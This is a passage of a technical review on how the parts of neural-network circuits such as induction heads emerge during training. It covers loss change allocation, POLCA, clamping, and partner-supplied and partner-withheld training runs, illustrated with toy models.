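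$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t)\,\bigl(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\bigr).$$

Each term in the sum is one weight's credit for one step. Adding the terms for all the weights in a head, over all steps, gives the head's total credit. A negative total means the head's movement lowered the loss. A weight gets no credit if it doesn't move, or if it moves while the loss doesn't depend on it.

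Under plain gradient descent on all the data, no term can be positive. In actual training, terms can be positive because the optimiser moves the weights using a small batch, while Lan and colleagues measure credit with the gradient on the whole training set. Momentum, which most optimisers use, can also make terms positive because it keeps weights moving in the direction of recent steps.

The approximation is poor if the gradient changes within a step. For ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 273,000 weights, it overstated the total fall in loss by 1,190 per cent. Lan and colleagues cut the error to 0.03 per cent by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, counting the middle one four times (Simpson's rule). They advise splitting a step further if its error is still too large.

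### One step of the toy models

Both toy models start at $a = b = 0.1$ and take one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. In the product model, the gradient for each weight is $-0.1 \times 0.99 = -0.099$, so each weight grows by 0.0099. Each weight's credit is $-0.099 \times 0.0099$, or about −0.00098.

| | Product model | Own-use model |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of $a$, simple formula | −0.00098 | −0.09980 |
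| Credit of $b$, simple formula | −0.00098 | −0.00098 |
| Sum of the two | −0.00196 | −0.10078 |
| True change in loss | −0.00206 | −0.09670 |
| Credit of $a$, Simpson's rule | −0.00103 | −0.09524 |
| Credit of $b$, Simpson's rule | −0.00103 | −0.00146 |

In the product model, the method credits both parts even though neither lowers the loss on its own, because the gradient for each part depends on the other's current value. The method therefore records which weight changes lowered the loss given the values of all the other weights.

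The simple formula gives $b$ the same credit in both models. With Simpson's rule, $b$ gets about 40 per cent more in the own-use model, because $a$ grows a lot during the step and makes $b$ more useful. The stand-alone value of $b$ is zero in both models. A more accurate calculation makes the credits add up to the true change, but it doesn't bring them closer to stand-alone values.

The split also depends on the order in which the parts grow. When both weights in the product model go from 0 to 1, the loss falls by ½ in total, whatever the order. If they grow together, each gets ¼. If $a$ grows fully before $b$ starts, $a$ gets nothing and $b$ gets the whole ½, since the loss falls only while $b$ is changing. The part completed last tends to get the credit, which could easily mislead someone studying a previous-token head that forms before its induction head.

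That sensitivity helps identify one possible history of a part, in which it grew by drift or as a side effect of other changes. If a previous-token head strengthens for a thousand steps and its weights get almost no credit, its growth wasn't lowering the loss during those steps, which would be good evidence for this history. The researcher should check that the near-zero total isn't a sum of large positive and negative terms, and should measure the loss on all the training data, because a smaller sample could miss text where the head lowers the loss on its own.

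A researcher can look for an own use directly by computing the allocation separately for each group of tokens, because the loss is an average over tokens and its gradient splits the same way. In the own-use model, the simple formula credits $a$ with −0.0899 on the term that involves $a$ alone and −0.0099 on the shared term, so about 90 per cent of its credit comes from a benefit that doesn't need $b$. The equivalent in a language model would be a previous-token head whose early credit comes mostly from tokens such as the first "pepper". Credit on copyable tokens would remain ambiguous, since it might depend on a half-formed partner.

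### Layers that raised the loss

Lan and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers. In ResNet-20 trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, an average of only 50.7 per cent of the weights lowered the loss at each step. Across all their networks, the average was between 50 and 58 per cent. Most weights alternated between lowering and raising the loss, and in ResNet-20 the average weight changed direction every 6.7 steps. The credit given to one weight at one step is therefore nearly meaningless, and only sums over many weights and steps are worth interpreting.

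Even whole layers can have the wrong sign. Over ten runs of ResNet-20, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss by their movement, while all the others lowered it. If this meant that the network would be better off without their learning, freezing them at their random initial weights should help. The results were mixed:

- With the first layer frozen in ResNet-20, the final loss was no better, because the neighbouring layers helped less.
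- With the last layer frozen in ResNet-20, the neighbouring layers also helped less, but the final training loss was significantly lower over ten runs.
- In another image network, AllCNN, the last layer also raised the loss by its movement, but freezing it made the final loss worse.

In AllCNN, the last layer's movement had harmful credit, but training still depended on it. The other layers had presumably learned to work with a changing last layer, and their credit was partly due to its movement. An allocation describes only the training run that took place, so finding out what would have happened if a part had never learned requires another run.

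Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates lagged too far behind. Weights swing back and forth across valleys in the loss while changes in the other weights reshape those valleys. A layer that lags may climb one side of a valley, raising the loss, and the slope may flatten before the layer can come back down. To test this, they reduced the momentum of the last layer only. A momentum of 0.9 means that each update uses information that is on average nine steps old. As they lowered this delay from nine steps to none, the last layer's effect on the loss changed almost linearly, from raising it to lowering it a great deal, and the neighbouring layers began to raise the loss instead. So small differences in timing between layers can change the sign of a part's credit without any change in the part's function.

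The study also found that layers tend to make their largest contributions at the same steps. In a three-layer network for recognising digits, peaks lined up across all layers 9.4 times on average when counted separately for each digit, compared with 0.4 times when the researchers shifted each layer by up to two steps. These shared peaks don't necessarily show that the layers depend on each other, because a step that happens to suit the training data well would also make independent parts peak together. Joint emergence concerns growth over hundreds or thousands of steps, so peaks that coincide at single steps are little evidence for or against it.

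Computing the exact allocation is slow because each step needs gradients over the whole training set. For ResNet-20, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or more than a day for the 5,000 steps of training. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) instead estimated the gradient from a newly sampled batch and averaged the results over 15 steps, which only doubled the training time of a translation transformer. On a set of 10,000 sentences, where they could also run the exact method, the two methods ranked the model's layers and embeddings almost identically (Kendall's rank correlation 0.905, where 1 is perfect agreement).

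That supports sampling for comparisons between whole layers, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough for a single head early in training, when the gains are tiny. In the full experiments, the last layer of the decoder got the most credit among the decoder's layers, and the word embeddings got very little. But Zhu and colleagues divide each group's credit by its number of weights, so a large embedding table would look unimportant if most of its entries belonged to rare words, even if its total credit were substantial.

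The credit each part gets depends on the path between checkpoints, though the total doesn't. In the product model, a different path can move all the credit from one part to the other. Researchers who have only widely spaced checkpoints and integrate along a straight line between them will therefore get the right total, but the credit of each part will belong to a path that training never took.

### POLCA: one direction and one example at a time

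Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extend the method to look for skills that develop suddenly while the average loss stays smooth. They point out that a polygenic token is hard to analyse from its loss alone, because its loss curve combines the effects of several skills. Projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA) separates these effects by following the loss on each example along chosen directions in the space of weights. A direction is a fixed combination of weight changes, such as raising one weight while lowering another. POLCA works in three stages.

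To choose the directions, the researchers first estimate the Hessian at regular checkpoints. This is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. They then add the direction of greatest curvature among those perpendicular to the directions already chosen. The sharpest directions often reflect weights swinging back and forth, so the researchers later discard any direction along which the average loss rose over training.

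Next they allocate the loss. For an example $x$ and a direction $u$ of length one, the change between two checkpoints is

$$\bigl(u\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\bigr)\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,m^2, \qquad m = u\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the movement along $u$ and $\lambda$ is the curvature of that example's loss in the same direction. The first term is the loss change allocation for a direction instead of a single weight. The second corrects for curvature. Computing $\lambda$ for every example would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the average curvature and from how much the gradient of each example changes. Adding the results over time gives the projected loss, which is the part of the example's loss history due to movement along $u$.

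Finally, for each direction separately, they group the examples whose projected losses change in similar ways over training. Since a token can belong to different groups for different directions, the method can find several skills involved in predicting one token.

### The carry in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters that adds two three-digit numbers. The answer has four digits, and some of them need a carry, as when 7 + 5 in the units column adds 1 to the tens.

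The tens digit makes a good example for the four-way comparison, because the ideal losses are easy to work out for random numbers. One part adds the two digits in the column, and the other determines whether there is a carry:

| What the network has | Loss on the tens digit |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 2.30 |
| Digit sum only | 0.69 |
| Carry only | 2.30 |
| Both parts | 0 |

Without the digit sum or the carry, all ten digits are equally likely, so the loss is log 10. The digit sum alone leaves two almost equally likely digits, which lowers the loss by 1.61 nats. The carry alone leaves all ten digits equally likely, so it doesn't lower the loss, although removing it from the complete circuit raises the loss by 0.69 nats. A network that computes the answer this way should learn the carry after the digit sum or at the same time.

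The loss curves of individual tokens separated the digit positions, which the network learns at different times, but not tokens with a carry from those without one. The table shows the highest share of carry tokens in any cluster, and the share of clusters whose main change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these late changes hidden breakthroughs.

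| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries | Late changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Allocation to 50 single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, directions from checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

For random numbers, a carry reaches the tens digit 45 per cent of the time and the hundreds digit almost half the time, so clustering the plain loss does little better than chance. The best POLCA cluster is nearly pure and contains 73.6 per cent of the carry tokens, excluding those the clustering set aside as outliers.

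The comparison slightly favors POLCA. Clustering the plain loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives a set for each direction, and the table reports the best cluster overall. The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. The version that follows single weights is a weak baseline because it uses only the 50 weights, out of 9 million, that were largest at the end of training.

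Random directions, given as many chances as the Hessian directions, still produced a cluster with 90.2 per cent carries. Much of the success in finding carries therefore comes from following individual examples along many directions, regardless of which directions are used. The Hessian matters much more for late changes, which were rare with random directions.

The way tokens were filtered could also explain the pure carry clusters. Before clustering along a direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues remove every token whose projected loss rose along it, which was 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens on average. Suppose movement along some direction made the network more likely to add 1 in every column. The loss would fall on tokens with a carry and rise on those without, so the filter would remove most tokens without a carry and leave an almost pure carry cluster, even though the network had not learned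 when to carry. Looking at the removed tokens would settle this. If the network has learned to detect carries, the loss should also fall on many tokens that don't need one.

The published formula dates each hidden breakthrough to the point where the slope of a curve increases most over 100 steps. On a falling curve, this is where the fall levels off, so it marks the end of the improvement rather than the start. Every curve has such a point, even if nothing sudden happened. The low figure for random directions makes it unlikely that the late changes are only noise, but a researcher who wants to know whether the carry formed after the digit sum should look at the curves themselves.

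### Grammar in a small language model

The second experiment used a three-layer transformer with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster that they could describe with one or two parts of speech, such as tokens that follow a punctuation mark. They then refined the labels by hand, using the examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

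One cluster contained cases of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss changed suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens changed smoothly. Along another direction, projected loss moved in opposite ways for two clusters. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking phrases that do something else, such as continue a list. Projected loss generally fell more on the improving cluster than it rose on the other. When the researchers clustered the ordinary loss instead, they found only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun made of several tokens, and no sudden changes except very early in training.

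These results are harder to judge than those for addition, because nobody knows which skills the model should have. Describing the words in a cluster also doesn't identify the components that predict them. To connect a cluster with a circuit, a researcher would need to find which heads have large weights in the cluster's direction and then remove those heads.

### Choosing directions that match the parts

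A sudden fall in a projected loss suggests that something changed along one direction in weight space. How the researcher chose that direction determines whether it corresponds to one part of a circuit, as the product model shows. At $a = b = 0.1$, both weights grow equally, so all the movement is along the direction in which they increase together, and that direction gets the entire credit of −0.00196. A POLCA plot would show a single event, although two parts were forming.

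The Hessian gives a curvature of 0.99 along the direction in which one weight grows and the other shrinks, and −0.97 along the direction in which they grow together. At this checkpoint, POLCA would therefore select the first direction, even though the weights don't move along it. It would find the second at the next checkpoint, once the first was on its list, but it would still describe the two weights as one unit.

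Directions that each lie entirely within one head's weights make more sense for testing separate parts. The method allows them because it works with any set of perpendicular directions. The credits would still not measure how much each head would lower the loss on its own.

Two kinds of approximation error also affect the result. The first comes from estimating the curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared the estimate with exact values for 400 tokens, ten checkpoints and five directions, and found a typical error of 0.145. This error probably matters little for finding carries, because leaving out the curvature term altogether changed the clusters only slightly. The second comes from movement outside the chosen directions. Fifty directions cover only a tiny part of a space with 9 million dimensions, and the projected losses add up to the true change only if nearly all the useful movement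 lies along those directions. Before concluding that a part contributed nothing, a researcher should measure the remainder by subtracting the projected losses from the actual change in loss.

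## Training with the partner supplied or withheld

To find out whether a part would have grown without its partner, a researcher has to train the network again and control what the partner does. The clearest design uses three runs with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order:

- In the free run, the whole network learns as usual.
- In the partner-supplied run, the partner works perfectly from the first step.
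- In the partner-withheld run, the partner has no effect at any step.

If the part grows and lowers the loss in the run where its partner is withheld, it is useful on its own. If it grows only in the other two runs, it depends on its partner.

### Three runs of the toy models

Suppose A, with strength $a$, is the part to test and B, with strength $b$, is its partner. Both strengths start at 0.01, except where the researcher holds $b$ at another value. The table gives the time at which $a$ reaches 0.5, again measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

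| | Product model | Own-use model |
|---|---|---|
| Both free | 4.06 | 0.62 |
| $b$ held at 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| $b$ held at 0 | never | 0.68 |

With $b$ at 1, the loss of the product model becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$. The plateau disappears, and $a$ reaches 0.5 at time 0.68, whereas the product $ab$ doesn't reach 0.5 until time 4.6 in the free run. The own-use model also learns quickly and smoothly with $b$ at 1, so the partner-supplied run looks much the same in both models, even though A is useless by itself in the product model. The models clearly differ with $b$ at 0, because $a$ never moves in the product model but grows almost as fast in the own-use model as it does in the free run.

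The free runs differ too, but only in speed, which also depends on the initial weights. If both weights of the product model start at 0.3 instead of 0.01, $a$ reaches 0.5 at time 0.61, almost the same time as in the own-use model. In a real network, nobody knows in advance how strong the initial version of a part is, so only the partner-withheld run reliably distinguishes the two models.

Comparing how long the part takes to grow in each run is also useful. Suppose A's own use is a hundred times weaker, so the second term of the own-use model is $\tfrac{0.01}{2}(1-a)^2$. Then $a$ reaches 0.5 at about time 3.7 in the free run and at about time 68 with $b$ held at 0. A has some value on its own, but in the free run it grows mostly because B is growing with it.

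### Why freezing the partner doesn't withhold it

An easy way to stop a partner from forming is to freeze its weights at their random starting values. This can give the wrong answer. If $b$ stays at 0.01 in the product model, the push on $a$ is

$$0.01\,(1 - 0.01a),$$

which is positive until $a$ reaches 100. So $a$ grows slowly towards 100 to compensate for the weak partner. It passes 0.5 at time 49. By about time 6,900 it has reached 50, and the loss has fallen by three quarters. A researcher who trained for long enough would conclude that A lowers the loss on its own, when in fact it has learned to work with a partner a hundredth of the normal strength. (With $b$ frozen at −0.01, $a$ would head for −100.)

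Setting $b$ to exactly zero avoids the problem. The equivalent in a transformer is to replace the partner's output with zero, or with a constant, at every training step. Weight decay makes freezing $b$ less misleading because it limits how far $a$ can grow. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $a$ would stop at about 0.1, but that is still ten times its starting value, and a sensitive progress measure would detect the growth.

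### Clamping the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues used clamping in a series of partner-supplied runs on the induction circuit. Clamping means holding chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. They took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen neurons.

The 50 characters and five labels give 78,400 training sequences of the form "A 0 B 1 A". The trained network also does well on 100 characters it has never seen and on pairs of labels that never occurred together in training, so it has learned to match and copy in general.

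Before clamping anything in the transformer, Singh and colleagues studied a toy model with three vectors that must all be right at once. A version with single numbers in place of the vectors shows why clamping helps. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, with all three numbers starting at 0.01. The product $abc$ reaches 0.5 at time 99. Holding $c$ at 1 turns this into the product model, which reaches 0.5 at time 4.6. Holding both $b$ and $c$ at 1 leaves only $a$ to learn, so the product reaches 0.5 at time 0.68 and the loss falls without a plateau. Singh and colleagues saw the same progression with vectors. They concluded that a researcher can look for the separate parts of a circuit by supplying more of it until the rest learns smoothly.

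They then applied this method to the five steps of the induction circuit, using a network with a single active second-layer head. The table shows the effect on the loss.

| What the clamp supplies | What the network still has to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Copying the previous token, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
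| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying the label | Much sharper fall, over about 75,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying the label | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential fall |

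Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting subcircuits are mainly responsible for the phase change: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of labels. Earlier work had focused on the first two and often treated copying as easy. The results held for five sets of initial weights.

The clamps isolate copying and matching, but none of them leaves only the previous-token head to learn. With copying supplied, the network still has to learn the previous-token head and matching together, and the loss falls suddenly. It is reasonable to guess that the previous-token head would learn smoothly with perfect partners, since the toy models behave this way, but these runs don't test it.

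### How the clamps work

To supply the matching, Singh and colleagues make the second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label. To supply the copying, they use the head's attention scores for the two labels in the context directly as the logits for those labels, and give the other three labels a very large negative logit. This clamp does slightly more than copy, because it also restricts the answer to the two labels in the context from the start.

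Supplying the previous-token head's output takes two passes through the network. In the first, Singh and colleagues give the second layer "A A 0 B A" instead of "A 0 B 1 A", so that each of the three middle positions holds the token that came before it in the original sequence, and they record where the second-layer head attends. In the second, the second layer gets the original sequence but uses the recorded attention, so it copies labels from the right places.

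Freezing the weights of a finished previous-token head would be simpler, but the benefit depends on which run the weights came from, as Singh and colleagues found when they froze first layers from other runs. An attention pattern doesn't have this problem. The activation clamp still differs from a real previous-token head, because in a normal network the current token and the copied one are added together in the same vector, and the second layer has to learn to separate them. The two passes keep them apart, which makes the task a little easier and may explain some of the speed-up in the third row of the table.

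A clamp can also remove something the network needs. When Singh and colleagues forced *all* the first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower. They suspect that some of these heads normally help the second layer copy labels and could not do so while clamped.

Their experiments with imperfect clamps, though run for a different purpose, show that withholding a partner means withholding it in every head that could do the same job. They fixed the attention of one second-layer head to an uneven mixture of the two labels, such as 0.7 on the correct one and 0.3 on the wrong one, and left the other second-layer heads free. As the mixture became more even, the smooth fall in loss gave way to the usual plateau and drop. At an even split, the network did not use the clamped head and built the circuit with the others.

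When the clamped head attended only to the *wrong* label, learning became smooth again. The network copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the one the clamped head attended to. With only two labels, a partner that always attends to the wrong one also identifies the right one. To withhold a partner, an experiment should therefore ensure that it provides no information.

### More classes and more labels

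Singh and colleagues used the clamps to explain why some versions of the task take longer to learn. Increasing the number of characters or labels delays the phase change. To see which part of the circuit caused the delay, they trained matching and copying separately, supplying the other parts each time.

With more characters, matching took longer to learn, but copying did not. This makes sense because a head needs more precise queries and keys to tell more characters apart. With more labels, copying took much longer to learn, and matching was unaffected. When only the previous-token head was supplied and the rest of the circuit learned together, either change delayed learning, and the curves no longer showed which part caused the delay. These results held for most initial weights, though some networks learned the task with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

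The two subcircuits respond to different changes in the data, which is probably the best evidence that the clamps isolate real parts of the circuit. This result also suggests that a large vocabulary could make induction heads form later in language models by making copying harder, a possible consequence for practitioners that Singh and colleagues mention.

### Clamping compared with progress measures

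Singh and colleagues also tested whether progress measures would have revealed the same parts. In the toy model, they tracked one vector through ordinary training, measuring how closely it pointed in the correct direction and calculating what the loss would be at each moment if the other two vectors were correct. Both measures showed a plateau followed by a sudden change, but the same vector learned smoothly when the other two were correct from the beginning. Correcting them only at a checkpoint does not remove the plateau, because the tracked vector has trained with weak partners until then.

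They found the same thing in the transformer. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they measured the loss after giving the network either perfect attention to the previous token or perfect attention to the correct label. The loss fell earlier with perfect attention to the correct label, which correctly indicated that copying develops faster than the rest of the circuit. But the loss fell suddenly in both cases, whereas in the clamped runs copying developed smoothly and only the larger group of steps showed a phase change. The progress measures therefore did not distinguish a single part from several parts that depend on each other.

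Progress measures aren't worse than clamped runs in general, because they describe when a part formed in a training run that researchers care about. A clamped run describes learning under conditions that never occur in normal training. A researcher who wants to explain a published model needs both.

### What supplying a partner leaves open

A smooth curve in a partner-supplied run shows that the remaining part contains no further pieces that each need the other to lower the loss, but not whether that part would have grown without its partner. In the product model, for example, $a$ learns smoothly when $b$ is 1, even though $a$ has no value on its own. The smooth curves for copying and matching therefore don't show that either one lowers the loss on its own.

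The two-pass method could be adapted to withhold the previous-token information. In the first pass, the second layer would get "A 0 B 1 A" with nothing added by the first layer, so the final "A" would have no match. In the second pass, the first layer would work normally, but all the second-layer heads would use the attention recorded in the first pass. The first layer could still affect the output directly and change what the second layer copies. If previous-token heads formed anyway and removing them raised the loss, they would have a use outside the induction circuit.

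There is little reason to expect that on this task, where only the final label counts. The experiment would be more interesting in a model trained on ordinary text.

### Building the previous-token step into the model

Olsson and colleagues supplied part of the circuit by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

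$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. In "A 0 B 1 A", the key at "0" now contains some of the key of the first "A", but the value at "0" is unchanged. A single head can therefore find the match and copy the label without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

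One-layer models with smeared keys gained the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and models with two or more layers gained it earlier than usual. Smearing the keys made a bigger difference in small models. Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning.

The rest of the circuit forms sooner when the previous-token step is available, but this result fits joint emergence and the alternative equally well. In the own-use model, $a$ would have grown without $b$, yet supplying $a$ still speeds up $b$, which reaches 0.5 at time 1.26 in the free run and at time 0.68 if $a$ is 1 from the start. Supplying a partner early helps whenever the partner would otherwise take time to form, regardless of why it forms.

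An ordinary one-layer language model is more informative about the previous-token head because it approximates a run with the partner withheld. It has no later layer that could use the head's output for induction. The skip-trigram heads that Elhage and colleagues found in such models suggest that a head attending one place back could lower the loss by itself on ordinary text. The approximation is crude because removing the second layer also removes everything else that layer does, and some first-layer heads may learn to do what a second layer normally would. Keeping both layers and withholding only the matching would avoid this.

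### Freezing one matrix at a time

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) came closer to a partner-withheld experiment. They generated sequences of 256 characters using the statistics of Shakespeare's text, except that in every sequence a few trigger characters were each always followed by a particular output character, chosen at random for that sequence. If "t" is a trigger and "k" its output, every "t" in that sequence is followed by "k". The model can't predict this the first time, but an induction circuit can predict it every time after that.

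They simplified a two-layer transformer, with one head in each layer, until only three matrices had to learn:

- The first-layer key matrix makes the first head attend to the previous position.
- The second-layer key matrix makes the second head match the current trigger to its earlier occurrence.
- The output matrix turns the character that the second head finds into a prediction.

Bietti and colleagues trained only three matrices and left everything else, including the embeddings, at its random initial values. The loss counted only output characters after the first occurrence of their trigger. They froze some of the three matrices for the first 300 iterations and tracked how many of the correct associations the others had learned.

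The output matrix learned the correct associations while both key matrices were still random, but the key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. So copying was useful on its own in this model, and the two parts that control attention did not visibly develop without it.

The output matrix can learn this early because evenly spread attention still includes the right character, which is also why $\gamma$ can be learned early in the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues. The right character appears slightly more often than usual and the others do not, so over many sequences the output matrix can learn which retrieved character should raise which prediction. Bietti and colleagues found a usable signal even in the first gradient step when they computed it from tens of thousands of characters. The predictions remained poor, however, because the head also retrieves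 many wrong characters.

Bietti and colleagues next compared the two key matrices. The second-layer keys were easier to learn with the first-layer keys frozen than the first-layer keys were with the second-layer keys frozen. Learning both together seemed to work better than learning either alone. The natural order of learning is therefore the output matrix, then the second-layer keys, then the first-layer keys. This order runs from the end of the circuit to its beginning, so the previous-token head is learned last. Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps in this order are enough to produce the circuit.

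The second-layer keys can learn before the first-layer keys, but this does not show that matching lowers the loss on its own, because freezing the first-layer keys does not withhold the first layer. Its random head still passes on a blurred mixture that includes the previous character, and the second head can learn to match against that, which is joint emergence. To test matching without any partner, Bietti and colleagues would have had to set the first layer's output to zero.

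These runs show that the key matrices are far slower to learn without a trained output matrix, but they can't show that the keys would never learn. A frozen random output matrix is a weak partner, and a weak partner can still help a little, as $b = 0.01$ does in the product model. Three hundred iterations may be too few for that help to show. Slight progress would also go unnoticed, because the measure of learning counts an association only if it is stronger than all its competitors.

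The loss also covered only predictions that require induction, so the previous-token head could lower it only by supporting induction. The experiment therefore did not test whether such a head is useful on its own in ordinary text. Bietti and colleagues did train a more realistic model, with learned embeddings and additional layers, on all the characters. With nothing frozen, its three matrices developed much as they did in the simplified model.

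### Borrowing parts from finished networks

Researchers have also supplied partners by copying weights from a finished training run and freezing them. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, repeat the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Its loss plateaued, then fell abruptly.

Freezing the embeddings and the attention weights at their final values removed the plateau, and the remaining layers learned quickly. The network still went through a long plateau when given either the finished feed-forward layer or both the finished embeddings and the finished final layer, which turns the result into predictions. Gopalani and Hu conclude that learning where to attend is the main bottleneck.

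In the product model, supplying either part speeds up the other equally, so the difference between these runs needs an explanation. The attention may be slow to learn even with a perfect partner. Or the finished feed-forward layer may be a poor partner for a network whose other weights are random, because it was trained on input in the form that the original network used. Singh and colleagues ran into this problem with frozen first layers. An activation clamp would help tell the two explanations apart, but ideal activations are harder to define for a feed-forward layer.

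Gopalani and Hu also multiplied the attention to the relevant positions by a constant, from a chosen step onwards. Multiplying by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 made it much longer. This is good causal evidence that attention controls the length of the plateau. However, a factor of 0.2 weakens the partner without withholding it. Their transformer has no softmax, so its attention values can grow to make up for the factor, just as $a$ grows to make up for a small $b$.

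Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report a more surprising result in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a harder version of the handwriting task with 12,800 kinds of character. When labels were random in every sequence, so that only an induction circuit could solve the task, the network stayed on its plateau and struggled to learn. When each character always kept the same label, the induction circuit appeared quickly, even though the network could also solve the task another way.

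The other way is to remember which label belongs to a character and look for that label in the context. Like an induction circuit, this strategy needs second-layer heads that attend to a label and copy it to the output. In the run where both strategies were possible, the network first used induction and later switched to remembered labels. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, but the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

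To test whether the shared second layer helps induction to form, the researchers took the finished second layer and output weights from this run and froze them in a new network. They trained the rest of the network on the task with random labels, and it learned quickly. Because the original network had used induction for a while, its second layer might have kept traces of that, so they repeated the experiment with a second layer from a run in which induction was never useful. In that run, the correct label appeared in the context but was not tied to a matching character, so only remembered labels could help.

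The second layer from this run also made induction possible, but only if it came from a checkpoint between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences. Later checkpoints had probably become too specialised for remembered labels.

This is strong evidence that part of an induction circuit can develop for another purpose and then be reused. The evidence covers the second layer, not the previous-token head, and it doesn't separate the second layer's copying from its matching. Copying is the more likely explanation, since both strategies need it and Bietti and colleagues show that it can develop first. The evidence also shows that a part's own use can help the circuit only temporarily, because the same reward that builds the part may later make it unsuitable for the circuit.

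The training run that produced those weights used data that did not reward induction, but did not restrict which parts the network could form. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used data in a similar way and found that a part controlling whether to use retrieved information formed only when training penalised retrieval without that part.

### What the runs cost

The three-run design takes little compute on small models. Singh and colleagues trained their 2024 networks on a 2018 laptop, where a run of a million sequences took about seven minutes with compiled code and would have taken about five and a half hours without it. At the faster speed, three runs for each of five seeds would take under two hours. Bietti and colleagues used one graphics processor for each run, plus 60 processor cores to generate data. Most of Gopalani and Hu's runs took a few hours on one graphics processor.

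Clamping takes roughly three times as much compute per iteration as a progress measure, according to Singh and colleagues, because training requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. Some clamps also need an additional forward pass. But runs with the partner supplied often finish early. If the remaining part learns in a small fraction of the usual time, the whole run can use less compute than evaluating a progress measure throughout ordinary training.

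A partner-withheld run doesn't have this advantage, since a part that hasn't grown yet might still grow. The run should last at least as long as the circuit takes to form in the free run, which is long enough to test whether the part's own use could explain its growth there. Training for much longer tests instead whether the part would ever grow without its partner. In the toy model with weak own use, $a$ does eventually grow without $b$, but far too slowly to explain what happens when both are free. For a large language model, the researcher could stop all three runs soon after the phase change normally occurs.

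## Suppressing a part during training to see what fails to develop

Suppressing one part of a circuit during training tests whether its partner can develop without it. It can also test whether the capability that seems to depend on the suppressed part still appears. Removing the part from a finished network can't settle this, because a part that mattered only early in training may be dispensable by the end, and one that was never necessary for learning may have become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage anyway.

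Researchers can suppress a part in several ways:

- They can ablate it at every training step, so that no other component can learn to use it.
- They can add a penalty to the loss, $L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda P$, where $P$ measures how far the part has formed. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the part and a negative one promotes it.
- They can apply either method for a limited time, then release the part and see whether it recovers.

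Leaving chosen tokens out of the loss can also suppress a part, by removing the reward for it.

### What a failure shows in the toy models

Suppose a researcher suppresses A and checks whether B develops. Both strengths start at 0.01. In the first test, the researcher holds $a$ at zero throughout training, and in the second, they add a penalty of $0.05\,|a|$ to the loss.

| | Product model | Own-use model |
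|---|---|---|
| Final $b$, nothing suppressed | 1 | 1 |
| Final $b$, $a$ held at 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Final $a$, with the penalty | 0 | 0.95 |
| Final $b$, with the penalty | 0.01 | 1.05 |

When $a$ stays at zero, B fails to develop in both models, so B depends on A. But we can't tell from this result whether A lowers the loss by itself, because A does so only in the own-use model and the result is the same in both.

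The penalty affects the two models differently because it competes with the prediction loss. It pulls $a$ down with a force of 0.05. At the start, the prediction loss pushes $a$ up with a force of 0.01 in the product model and 1.00 in the own-use model, so the penalty eliminates A in the product model but hardly affects it in the own-use model. The weakest penalty that keeps a part from growing is therefore a rough measure of how strongly the loss pushes that part to grow at that point in training. A capability may also survive a penalty simply because the penalty was too weak.

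### Syntactic attention in BERT

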